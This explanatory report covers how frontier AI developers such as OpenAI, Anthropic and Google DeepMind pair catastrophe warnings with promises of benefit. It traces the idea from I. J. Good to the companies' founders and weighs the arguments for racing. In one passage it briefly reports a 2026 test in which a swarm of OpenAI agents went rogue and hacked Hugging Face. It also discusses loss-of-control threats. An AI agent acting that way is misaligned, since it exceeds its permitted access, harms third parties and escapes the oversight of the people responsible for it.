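# Why AI developers warn of catastrophe and promise large benefits, and how the combination is read

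## What do AI developers say about the dangers and benefits of their work?

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and perhaps end human life. They also say it could cure diseases, speed up science and make nearly everyone richer. They often say both in one interview or on one web page. In this report, a "paired message" is a statement that combines such a warning with such a promise, or a company's steady practice of making such statements. Makers of other products seldom volunteer so much about the harm their products might do, and observers disagree about why AI companies do it.

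The companies in question are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas older AI did one fixed task. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its co-founder Sam Altman runs the company. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its co-founder and chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to work at OpenAI. Google DeepMind makes Gemini and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026).

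All three men expect AI to match human ability in every area before long. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Benjamin Larsen, the World Economic Forum's AI safety lead, described it on a Forum podcast in early 2026 as a system that can learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human's. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%.

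### Catastrophe, extinction and p(doom)

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the breakdown of essential systems. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a review of what large companies disclose about AI, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. These thresholds are very different, since one bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic that killed two million people would be a catastrophe, but it would not bring humanity close to extinction.

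People in the field also share their p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to extinction or a similar disaster. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) agreed in response that AI could kill humanity. He put the odds of this happening in the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

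Such a figure is a judgement, because there are no past cases to calculate it from. Two people who give the same number may have different disasters and different deadlines in mind. It is also easy to confuse the figure with others of about the same size. In a survey that Saeri and colleagues drew on, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. The experts were estimating the chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion, not the chance that everyone dies.

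The harms that developers fear are mostly of two kinds. One is misuse, where a person uses AI to hurt others. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, gives the example of models capable enough to make it easier to create a new pathogen. The other is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, foresees agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) whose weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) are not in any single place "that a human can pull the plug on" (Axios, 2026).

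In a modest precedent for loss of control, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts other people's models. Altman told Axios that he would not conclude much from that one incident, and he based his case for caution on how fast the models were improving.

### The promise, the warning and the builder

A full paired message has three parts: a promise of benefits, a warning of danger, and a claim, sometimes only implied, that the company should be among those that build the technology. Short statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain all three, though not in equal strength.

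Anthropic comes closest to a pure example of a developer that both warns of catastrophe and promises large benefits. Its mission page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, lists "Hold light and shade" among the company's values and explains that AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity if things go badly" and create "unprecedented benefits for humanity if things go well". Two items further down, Anthropic describes itself as a "safety-first company" that wants to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to make the safest systems and Anthropic sets the standard for the rest. It calls building trustworthy systems a collective responsibility and adds "and the market agrees", openly presenting safety as good business too. On its home page, Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation "dedicated to securing [AI's] benefits and mitigating its risks". This legal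 form obliges it to balance shareholders' interests with the public's.

In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's Altman promises "widespread flourishing at a level that is currently difficult to imagine". He also warns of new pathogens, cyberattacks, and a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He says OpenAI's role is to prevent such concentrated control by putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible".

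OpenAI is one of the likeliest members of any such handful, which is an obvious problem. Wide access does not solve this problem either, because people who use ChatGPT have no say in what OpenAI trains next. Altman says that democratic processes, and not AI labs alone, should make the key decisions, but he does not explain how they would bind his company. He also recalls that OpenAI once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early model, and calls that worry "misplaced" in retrospect. This is odd in a document that contains new warnings, although he credits the episode with teaching OpenAI to release its systems in stages and learn from each release.

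By September his tone was graver. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he told Axios at a G20 summit, and he suspected that progress on safety would from then on set the pace of OpenAI's work. He still promised benefits, saying he expected his company's next model to invent "new things in a way that matters". He also continued to vouch for OpenAI as a developer. He told the US commerce secretary that its people were "the pragmatic centrists", who wished to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism, and he told a technology journalist that he wanted the public to see OpenAI as "the most responsible company".

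Google DeepMind says the least in writing of the three. It writes on its website that AI could be "one of the most important and beneficial technologies ever invented", but says little about danger there beyond a promise to build AI "safely and responsibly". Hassabis was more explicit in July 2026, when he was still chief executive. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called the cyber risks of current AI "warning shots". He said the same capabilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist within 18 months in open-source models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. He also expected danger from the big laboratories' future models.

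In the manifesto he published at the same time, Semafor reported, Hassabis promised "a new age for humanity", greater than the Industrial Revolution, if people deploy the technology responsibly. Google DeepMind mostly cites its competence as the reason it should build the technology, pointing to its "world-class talent" and a record that includes AlphaFold, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. Hassabis asked for an American standards body to test every developer's models, including his own company's, rather than asking the public to trust his laboratory above its rivals.

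Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all say that AI will turn out splendidly if people handle it well and terribly if they handle it badly. None of them forecasts disaster, and all three distance themselves from the word "doomer", the field's slang for someone who thinks AI will probably or certainly destroy humanity. Amodei said at Davos that he was not one, and Altman told Axios that he did not want to "go too doomer". Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a summary of the Davos session, reports that Hassabis and Amodei both rejected the extreme scenarios while granting that the risks are real. In 2023, however, all three signed a one-sentence public statement that explicitly named extinction. Their conditional view leaves room for the builder's claim, because if the outcome depends on how AI is handled, it matters a good deal who handles it.

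### One premise under both halves

AI developers' promises and warnings rest on the same premise, that AI will become very powerful. At Davos in January 2026, in a session the World Economic Forum later released as a podcast, Amodei said that AI is "going to be incredibly powerful" and that it will therefore help to cure cancer and may help to eradicate tropical diseases. He said there are also "immense and grave risks". In the same session, Hassabis called AI a "dual purpose technology" that bad actors could turn to harmful ends.

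The same capabilities can make a model both useful and dangerous. A model with enough biological knowledge to help design a drug may also be able to help design a pathogen. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an intruder exploit them. An agent that works for days without supervision is useful partly because nobody has to watch it, but the lack of supervision also makes it dangerous if it goes wrong.

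The warnings and the promised benefits both assume that AI is becoming very powerful, so anyone who doubts that assumption has reason to discount both. Many people do doubt it. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI for search and help with emails, finds it handy at best, and does not understand the fuss. It also describes an Anthropic employee who watches the newest systems all day and is sometimes frightened by them. Their views differ partly because AI labs work with models weeks before the public gets them, so outsiders cannot fully check a company's claim about AI's power when the company makes it.

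If AI will be powerful, large benefits and large harms are both possible, but the likelihood of either remains open. Nor does AI's power establish the third part of the message, that Anthropic or OpenAI ought to build it. For that, a company needs further claims, for instance that somebody else will build it anyway and be less careful. The main tension in the paired message is between the warning and the conduct of the people who give it. Axios asks the natural question: "Then why are you racing to build it?"

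### How unusual is it for a company to warn about AI?

Most large companies give no public warning about AI. Saeri and colleagues, most of them at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, studied the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 chosen at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In early 2026 they searched the companies' websites and used a language model to filter 13,999 search results, with a human reviewer making the final decision on each document. This left 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model then marked passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. The researchers also invited corrections from 178 of the companies, and 16 replied.

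Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. For the largest 1,000, the estimate is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. The second figure is an extrapolation in which each of 100 randomly drawn companies represents nine, which implies that about 65 of the randomly drawn companies acknowledged no risk.

Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most risks. The thirteen in the top 100, which include Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, acknowledged an average of 8.1 risks out of 24, compared with 3.8 for companies that build specialised AI and 2.9 for the whole top 100. The thirteen varied widely (the standard deviation was 5.7), which is unsurprising because the leaders of some large technology firms play down the danger.

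This is a count of topics, so a sentence about biased hiring software adds as much to it as a sentence about extinction. Eleven of the thirteen developers acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act in conflict with human goals or values. No other company in the top 100 acknowledged misalignment. Across the full list of risks, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relation between how severe experts judged a risk to be and how many companies acknowledged it (rank correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28).

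None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the danger of developers or states racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Yet Alphabet is one of them, and Hassabis had told the Davos audience in January that racing would make it much harder to build safe systems. The discrepancy is probably because the researchers coded company documents, not executives' remarks at public events. If so, a company's leader can give the warning for years without it appearing in the company's formal documents.

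The sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek because the researchers could rank only companies with publicly traded shares. The 62% is therefore good evidence that silence is normal among big firms, but it doesn't cover OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies best known for both warning of catastrophe and promising large benefits.

### Five readings

When a company warns of catastrophe while spending heavily to speed up the work, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios puts it. Some critics see the warnings as advertising, which works by implying that a product powerful enough to threaten the world must be worth buying or investing in. Others see a bid for influence over the law, which could end in regulatory capture, where rules serve the firms they regulate rather than the public. According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential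 risk lowers concern about harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination. A fourth group thinks the warnings protect reputations, because a company that admits danger early looks honest and can later point out that it gave notice. A fifth reading is that the people who issue the warnings sincerely believe them and are trying to act accordingly. This reading is compatible with the other four, since a person can believe a warning and also gain from giving it.

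## How did the two messages come to be joined?

Writers joined the promise of AI to the warning decades before there were AI companies. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, lectured at IBM in 1959 on machines modelled on the brain. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of that lecture, Good (1959) supposed that engineers might one day build a machine good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over every problem of science and nobody had to work. He did not know whether this would lead to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought it would depend on how the machines handled the problem, but he also wanted people to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That brings his view closer to that of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, who now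 say the outcome depends on people.

Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that medicine would make "giant strides every month". His warnings were milder this time. He expected unemployment, and also overpopulation, because machines would have eliminated disease. He wanted the world to end up with a single such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

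*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good's best-known paper, opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building such a machine early. Good defines it as a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested a million times as much for the machine, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might turn out to be negative, so his estimate allowed for either huge benefit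 or huge harm.

The documentary maker James Barrat researched Good's life for a book on AI risk. In an excerpt from the book, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he points out that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening sentence and the condition that the machine be docile. Barrat also learned that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

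Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, made the same shift much faster. At 17, he announced his new web pages to a mailing list in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which offered "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an interim meaning of life. (The Singularity is the point at which minds smarter than human ones take over the course of events.) In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. A year later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether a smarter-than-human mind would benefit the world at all, and how to design one that would. On his website he calls everything he wrote up to 2002 obsolete, and describes his 2008 chapter as treating AI "as both a potential catastrophe and a potential solution".

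By about 2010 his institute held this position as well. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had called for restrictions on dangerous technologies, including AI. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* replies that AI could cause human extinction, but that well-designed AI could bring "similarly enormous benefits", such as an end to disease. The paper adds that those benefits, and the advantage AI would give to whoever had it, would make a treaty restricting it very difficult to enforce. The institute preferred to promote "Friendly AI", a system with benevolent motives that stay fixed while it improves itself.

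In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the clearest early argument for building superintelligence despite the danger. He could hardly think of a problem that a superintelligence would not solve or help to solve. He also described one whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He concluded that humanity should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that if it is feasible, somebody will build it sooner or later, so humanity has to take that gamble anyway. He added that taking it sooner could spare humanity some other gambles, because a superintelligence could remove dangers such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

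Suppose nanotechnology has a probability *n* of destroying humanity and superintelligence a probability *s*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity survives both with probability (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*). If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the probability is 1 − *s*, which is higher. This argument for hurrying assumes that *s* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. With *n* at 5% and *s* at 20%, hurrying gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. If researchers could use a delay to bring *s* down to 10%, waiting would give it an 85.5% chance. Much of the later debate over whether to slow AI down is about how much a delay would reduce *s*.

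All three parts of the paired message were in print by 2003, including the claim that somebody ought to build the AI. None of these writers was selling an AI product. The companies added the claim that they should be the ones to build it.

### The founders take it up

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, won a prize from the Canadian arm of Yudkowsky's institute for his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A 2023 TIME profile of Legg described the company's mission as solving intelligence by developing AGI, then using AGI to solve humanity's problems. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran.

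DeepMind's mission contains only the promise, but Legg gave the warning elsewhere. In a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong, he called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within a year or so of human-level AI, and he doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He thought too few people were aware of the problem, but he was wary of raising the alarm. He said that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

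In an online discussion, Legg said he aimed to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since the first was likely to be the one that mattered. This is the core of the case for starting a company, because anyone who accepts it has a reason to be involved when the first one is developed.

Legg's later statements are more hopeful. In 2023 he still put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, as he had in 2011. But he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would by then have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. His earlier range of 5% to 50% was for the chance of extinction, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. He also continued to raise the risks with job applicants, partly to see how they reacted. DeepMind's chief operating officer said that talking to him had made her worry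 about her children's future.

Altman's case is odder, because he published his warning before he founded the company. In early 2015, while running the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote in two posts on his personal blog, *Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* (Altman, 2015), that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine could kill people without hating them, because almost any goal could make use of resources that people are using. He granted that such a machine could solve many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case". He wanted governments to regulate development through a new agency, inspect what companies' systems could do, and require safeguards against accidents.

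The posts also show how the idea spread. Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, and "especially" Dario Amodei.

In December Altman and Elon Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit. The founding announcement, *Introducing OpenAI*, put the promise and the warning in one sentence, saying it was "hard to fathom" how much human-level AI could benefit society and "equally hard to imagine" how much it could damage society if people built or used it wrongly. The founders' remedy was to make AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", a phrase quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). In an interview reported in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said he feared "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any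 human".

In his blog posts he had worried mainly about a different danger, a machine that nobody controls, and sharing does little to prevent that. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made this objection within days on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in a parable about a cheap nuclear device that blows up half the world unless its builder gets everything exactly right. In the story, elites who fear that one country will monopolise the device post instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are gone. OpenAI later became less open, beginning with its hesitation over releasing GPT-2 in 2019.

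Amodei was leading research at OpenAI by then. He left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, over what Axios calls concerns about ethics, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Their first public statements were milder than Altman's posts. They wrote that the large AI systems of the day could bring significant benefits but could also be unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, and that Anthropic would do research to fix that. The company's founding was more novel than its statements. DeepMind's founders had warned about AI in general, and OpenAI's had worried about a monopolist. Anthropic's founders had worked at a laboratory that already professed to put safety first, and they were betting that another one could do better.

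### How fear and hope raise money

The sociology of expectations explains part of what was going on. It studies how promises and fears attract money, staff and political attention to a technology before anyone can know whether they are accurate. Harro van Lente, one of the field's founders, described a cycle through which an expectation can help bring about the thing expected. Researchers promise something, and funders who accept the promise give them money and room to work. The researchers are then required to deliver what they promised. Rivals join in so as not to be left behind, which makes the promise more credible.

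Good had noticed in his 1959 lecture that publicity could bring in funding. He listed what the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had contributed with his perceptron, an early artificial neural network. The first item was that Rosenblatt had "selected a good name" and got a lot of publicity, which had brought in a grant of $100,000. In 1965 Good wrote that his own ultraintelligent machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

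Someone who fears AI and thinks the best remedy is to build it carefully has a reason to fund the same laboratory as someone who simply wants the benefits. In August 2015 *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded that Musk had given $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, when the institutes working on the problem had budgets of about $1 million. Four months later, OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million.

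Sociologists of expectations explain how an argument from a few essays could come to influence how billions of dollars are spent. Their explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying. It also can't establish whether the expectations are true, because it could describe a sound forecast and a bubble in much the same terms.

### Two open letters in 2023

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 suddenly gave the argument a mass audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed the letter, which warned of "an out-of-control race" but also promised that humanity could enjoy a flourishing future with AI if it took its time. Few people at the leading laboratories signed. Musk did, although he had registered his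 own AI company that month. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought a pause was far too weak. He now wanted governments to shut down large training runs indefinitely and, like Good, had given up the case for building advanced AI.

In the second letter, published on 30 May and 22 words long, the non-profit Center for AI Safety wrote that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In his New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton and Bengio had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks with Yann LeCun of Meta, who had not signed.

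Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that the May statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. That was true of some signatories, but hardly of Altman, who had published his worries in blog posts eight years earlier. Hendrycks had kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies could all sign. It didn't mention benefits, which made it a purer warning than anything the companies had published themselves. It was also easy to sign because it asked nothing definite of the laboratories. Three chief executives signed it, though the laboratories' leaders had stayed away from the March letter, which asked for a six-month pause in some of their work.

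Critics replied the same day. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the whole thing looked to her "like a media stunt". She thought it served to make the companies' technology seem far more powerful than it was and to draw attention away from harms such as bias, surveillance and the theft of creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, saw it as a way for companies like OpenAI to "control the narrative". Vice added that Altman had said the week before that OpenAI might leave the European Union over its planned AI law.

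The history counts against the simplest version of Bender's charge. Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the argument with no product to promote, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. But the warning could still serve as publicity, and its origins don't explain why chief executives with products to sell repeated it that May.

### Atoms for Peace

A week before the extinction statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency grew out of a speech that paired a warning with a promise. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly how destructive nuclear weapons had become, then proposed an agency to apply fissile material to medicine, farming and electricity generation. The American stockpile still grew under his government, from just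 over a thousand warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Sharing nuclear technology also carried dangers. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States.

Eisenhower and Altman each described a danger, promised benefits and continued to build. But Eisenhower did not have to persuade anyone that the danger existed, because the world knew about Hiroshima. The benefits were the speculative part. In 2023 the danger was more speculative, since people could already use ChatGPT but nobody could point to an AI catastrophe. Eisenhower was also an elected head of state whose government controlled the nuclear material. Altman was asking governments to supervise an industry in which his company was competing for customers and capital, so listeners had more reason to wonder what he stood to gain.

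### Benefits, rivals and lighter rules

By February 2024 the emphasis was beginning to shift. Amodei, who had raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic, put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios, and added that otherwise "it'll go really, really great". His own words, in an interview the previous autumn, had been about something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which need not kill everyone. Altman had thought in 2015 that the good outcome was not the default, but Axios now summarised his view as being that AI would probably be great and that people must take care it did not destroy humanity. An OpenAI vice president, asked about the doomers' view, said "I just don't know".

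That October Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay almost entirely about AI's benefits. He suggested that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He explained that he had said little about the benefits before partly because AI companies that talk them up can sound like propagandists. Bender, by contrast, suspected that the warnings were the advertising.

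Politics was moving in the same direction. In January 2025 Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. In March OpenAI urged the White House to override state AI laws, citing competition from China.

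The change on regulation is clearest in Altman's statements. In 2015 he dismissed the worry that rules would slow America down and let somebody else build superhuman AI first, because he did not think "a little bit of regulation" could overcome American companies' head start. In May 2023 he supported government licences for the makers of the most powerful models, including before a Senate committee. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In June 2025 he published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*.

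In his defence, a licence is more than a little regulation, and even in 2015 he wanted rules with "minimal drag on innovation". Chinese laboratories had also come much closer since then. But OpenAI had changed too, from an idea into a company with a great deal to lose from licensing, and his statements alone cannot show which change mattered more. The sociology of expectations suggests that his message may also have changed because his audience did. In 2015 he needed to persuade researchers and worried donors, but by 2025 he needed to persuade investors, who want returns, and a government that wanted to beat China.

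Amodei's message changed less. He too wrote about beating authoritarian rivals, and he pressed for tighter controls on selling chips to China. But in 2025 he publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Some of the industry's leaders softened their warnings, at different times and by different amounts, but the industry as a whole did not drop them.

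### The warnings return

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI to accompany his earlier one on its benefits. He complained that opportunity had replaced risk as the driver of political decisions, although the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. Hassabis followed with his "warning shots" interview in July. Altman, who had called the Singularity gentle 15 months earlier, spoke of "unknown waters" in September, the month Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

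Hassabis's warning was also more specific than the 22-word extinction statement of 2023. It gave a period of 18 months, so outsiders can check it once that period has passed, which nobody could do with the 2023 statement.

The proposed remedies had changed too. In 1962 Good wanted the United Nations to be in charge, and in 2023 Altman and his colleagues wanted an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. In 2026 Hassabis asked for a standards body led by the United States. By then the stark language of 2023 had returned, while the national competition of 2025 continued.

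## What reasons do developers give for building what they call dangerous?

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

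Developers' essays make four arguments, often without separating them. The first is that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should lead. The second is that safety researchers need the most advanced models to study. The third is that delay means deaths that AI could prevent. The fourth is that people must hear about both the dangers and the benefits to prepare. Only the first is a reason for a company to try to lead. A company could study advanced models without selling them, and anybody can warn the public without building anything.

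The case for a careful builder also assumes that the danger depends on how people build AI. Amodei rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that safeguards deal with most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the best practice Anthropic aims for is "woefully inadequate" for a company heading towards superintelligence.

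### Somebody else would build it

Amodei made this argument most fully in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right mix of data and computing power. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce a deal. In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern AI. The company says that democracies already have much more computing power than China and that their main task is not to squander this advantage.

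OpenAI makes a different version of the argument. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that the benefits were too great for society to give up AGI for ever, so society and the developers had to work out how to get it right. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in November 2026, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and credits competition with preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI therefore sees having many developers as partly a safeguard, whereas Anthropic's case depends on which developers are ahead. The two ideas are in tension, since each additional competitor gives careful developers another reason to hurry.

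Amodei relies on a "race to the top" to make the rest of the industry safer. Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. He particularly stresses recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

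One objection is that people who build AI because they think it is coming anyway help to bring it about. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this gives its rivals a reason to do both. The companies' history partly supports him. The founders of OpenAI, and later those of Anthropic, responded to their worries about AI by starting another competitor.

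Amodei partly concedes the point. He writes that the race to the top works better for a company that leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He answers that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission, and that its record shows the strategy was right. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't. He also notes Amodei's remark that a company can pull others upward without being in first place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

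### When does joining a race make it safer?

A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a careless company is certain to lead if a careful one stays out. AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the careless company leads, and a 10% chance if the careful one does. If the careful company joins, it has a 20% chance (*q*) of taking the lead, but its arrival makes everyone hurry, which adds 3 percentage points (*s*) to the risk whoever leads.

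If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins, the risk is 0.8 × 20% under the careless leader, plus 0.2 × 10% under the careful one, plus the 3 points from hurrying, which makes 21%. Joining has gained 2 points and cost 3. In general, joining lowers the total risk only if

*q* × (risk under a careless leader − risk under a careful one) > *s*.

With the other numbers unchanged, the careful company would reduce the danger by joining only if its chance of leading were above 30%, the gap between the two leaders were more than 15 points, or the added danger from speeding up were below 2 points. So a company can be sincerely careful and safer than its rivals and still make the world more dangerous by joining them.

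People dispute all of these inputs. Anthropic's *q* must have looked small when seven people left OpenAI to found the company, but by September 2026 even a critic, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as currently winning the race. Still, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the current leader may not lead when it matters.

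The gap in risk between careful and careless leaders is harder to estimate. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, even a careful leader who builds it soon is very dangerous. If the risks are, say, 50% and 45% instead of 20% and 10%, the gain from joining shrinks to one percentage point. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states suggests a wider gap, because a dictatorship with superintelligence might do great harm even if its AI obeyed it perfectly.

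Nobody has measured *s*. Amodei admits it is above zero, but to estimate it he would have to know how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

The formula also leaves out the race to the top. Suppose that the careful company's example lowers the risk under a careless leader by 2 points, to 18%. Joining then gives a risk of 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 10% + 3%, or 19.4%, which is slightly better than staying out. Anthropic's case can therefore hold even if its chance of winning is low, provided its example changes its rivals' behaviour in ways that reduce the risk. Amodei's recruitment story is evidence that rivals change their behaviour, but little evidence that the changes reduce the risk, since a practice that attracts job applicants need not prevent catastrophes.

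The calculation is about whether to enter the field. Anthropic's founders made that choice in 2021, and any acceleration their entry caused has already happened. A company already near the front must instead decide how fast to go, and the same considerations can lead to a different answer.

### Safety research needs powerful models

*Core Views on AI Safety*, published by Anthropic in 2023, says that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety techniques work only on large models. The company acknowledged that research meant to make AI safe might hasten dangerous AI, but argued that a laboratory that stayed too far behind would be studying the wrong systems. Anthropic said it didn't know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If the problem turned out to be practically unsolvable, the company saw its job as gathering the evidence and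 warning others.

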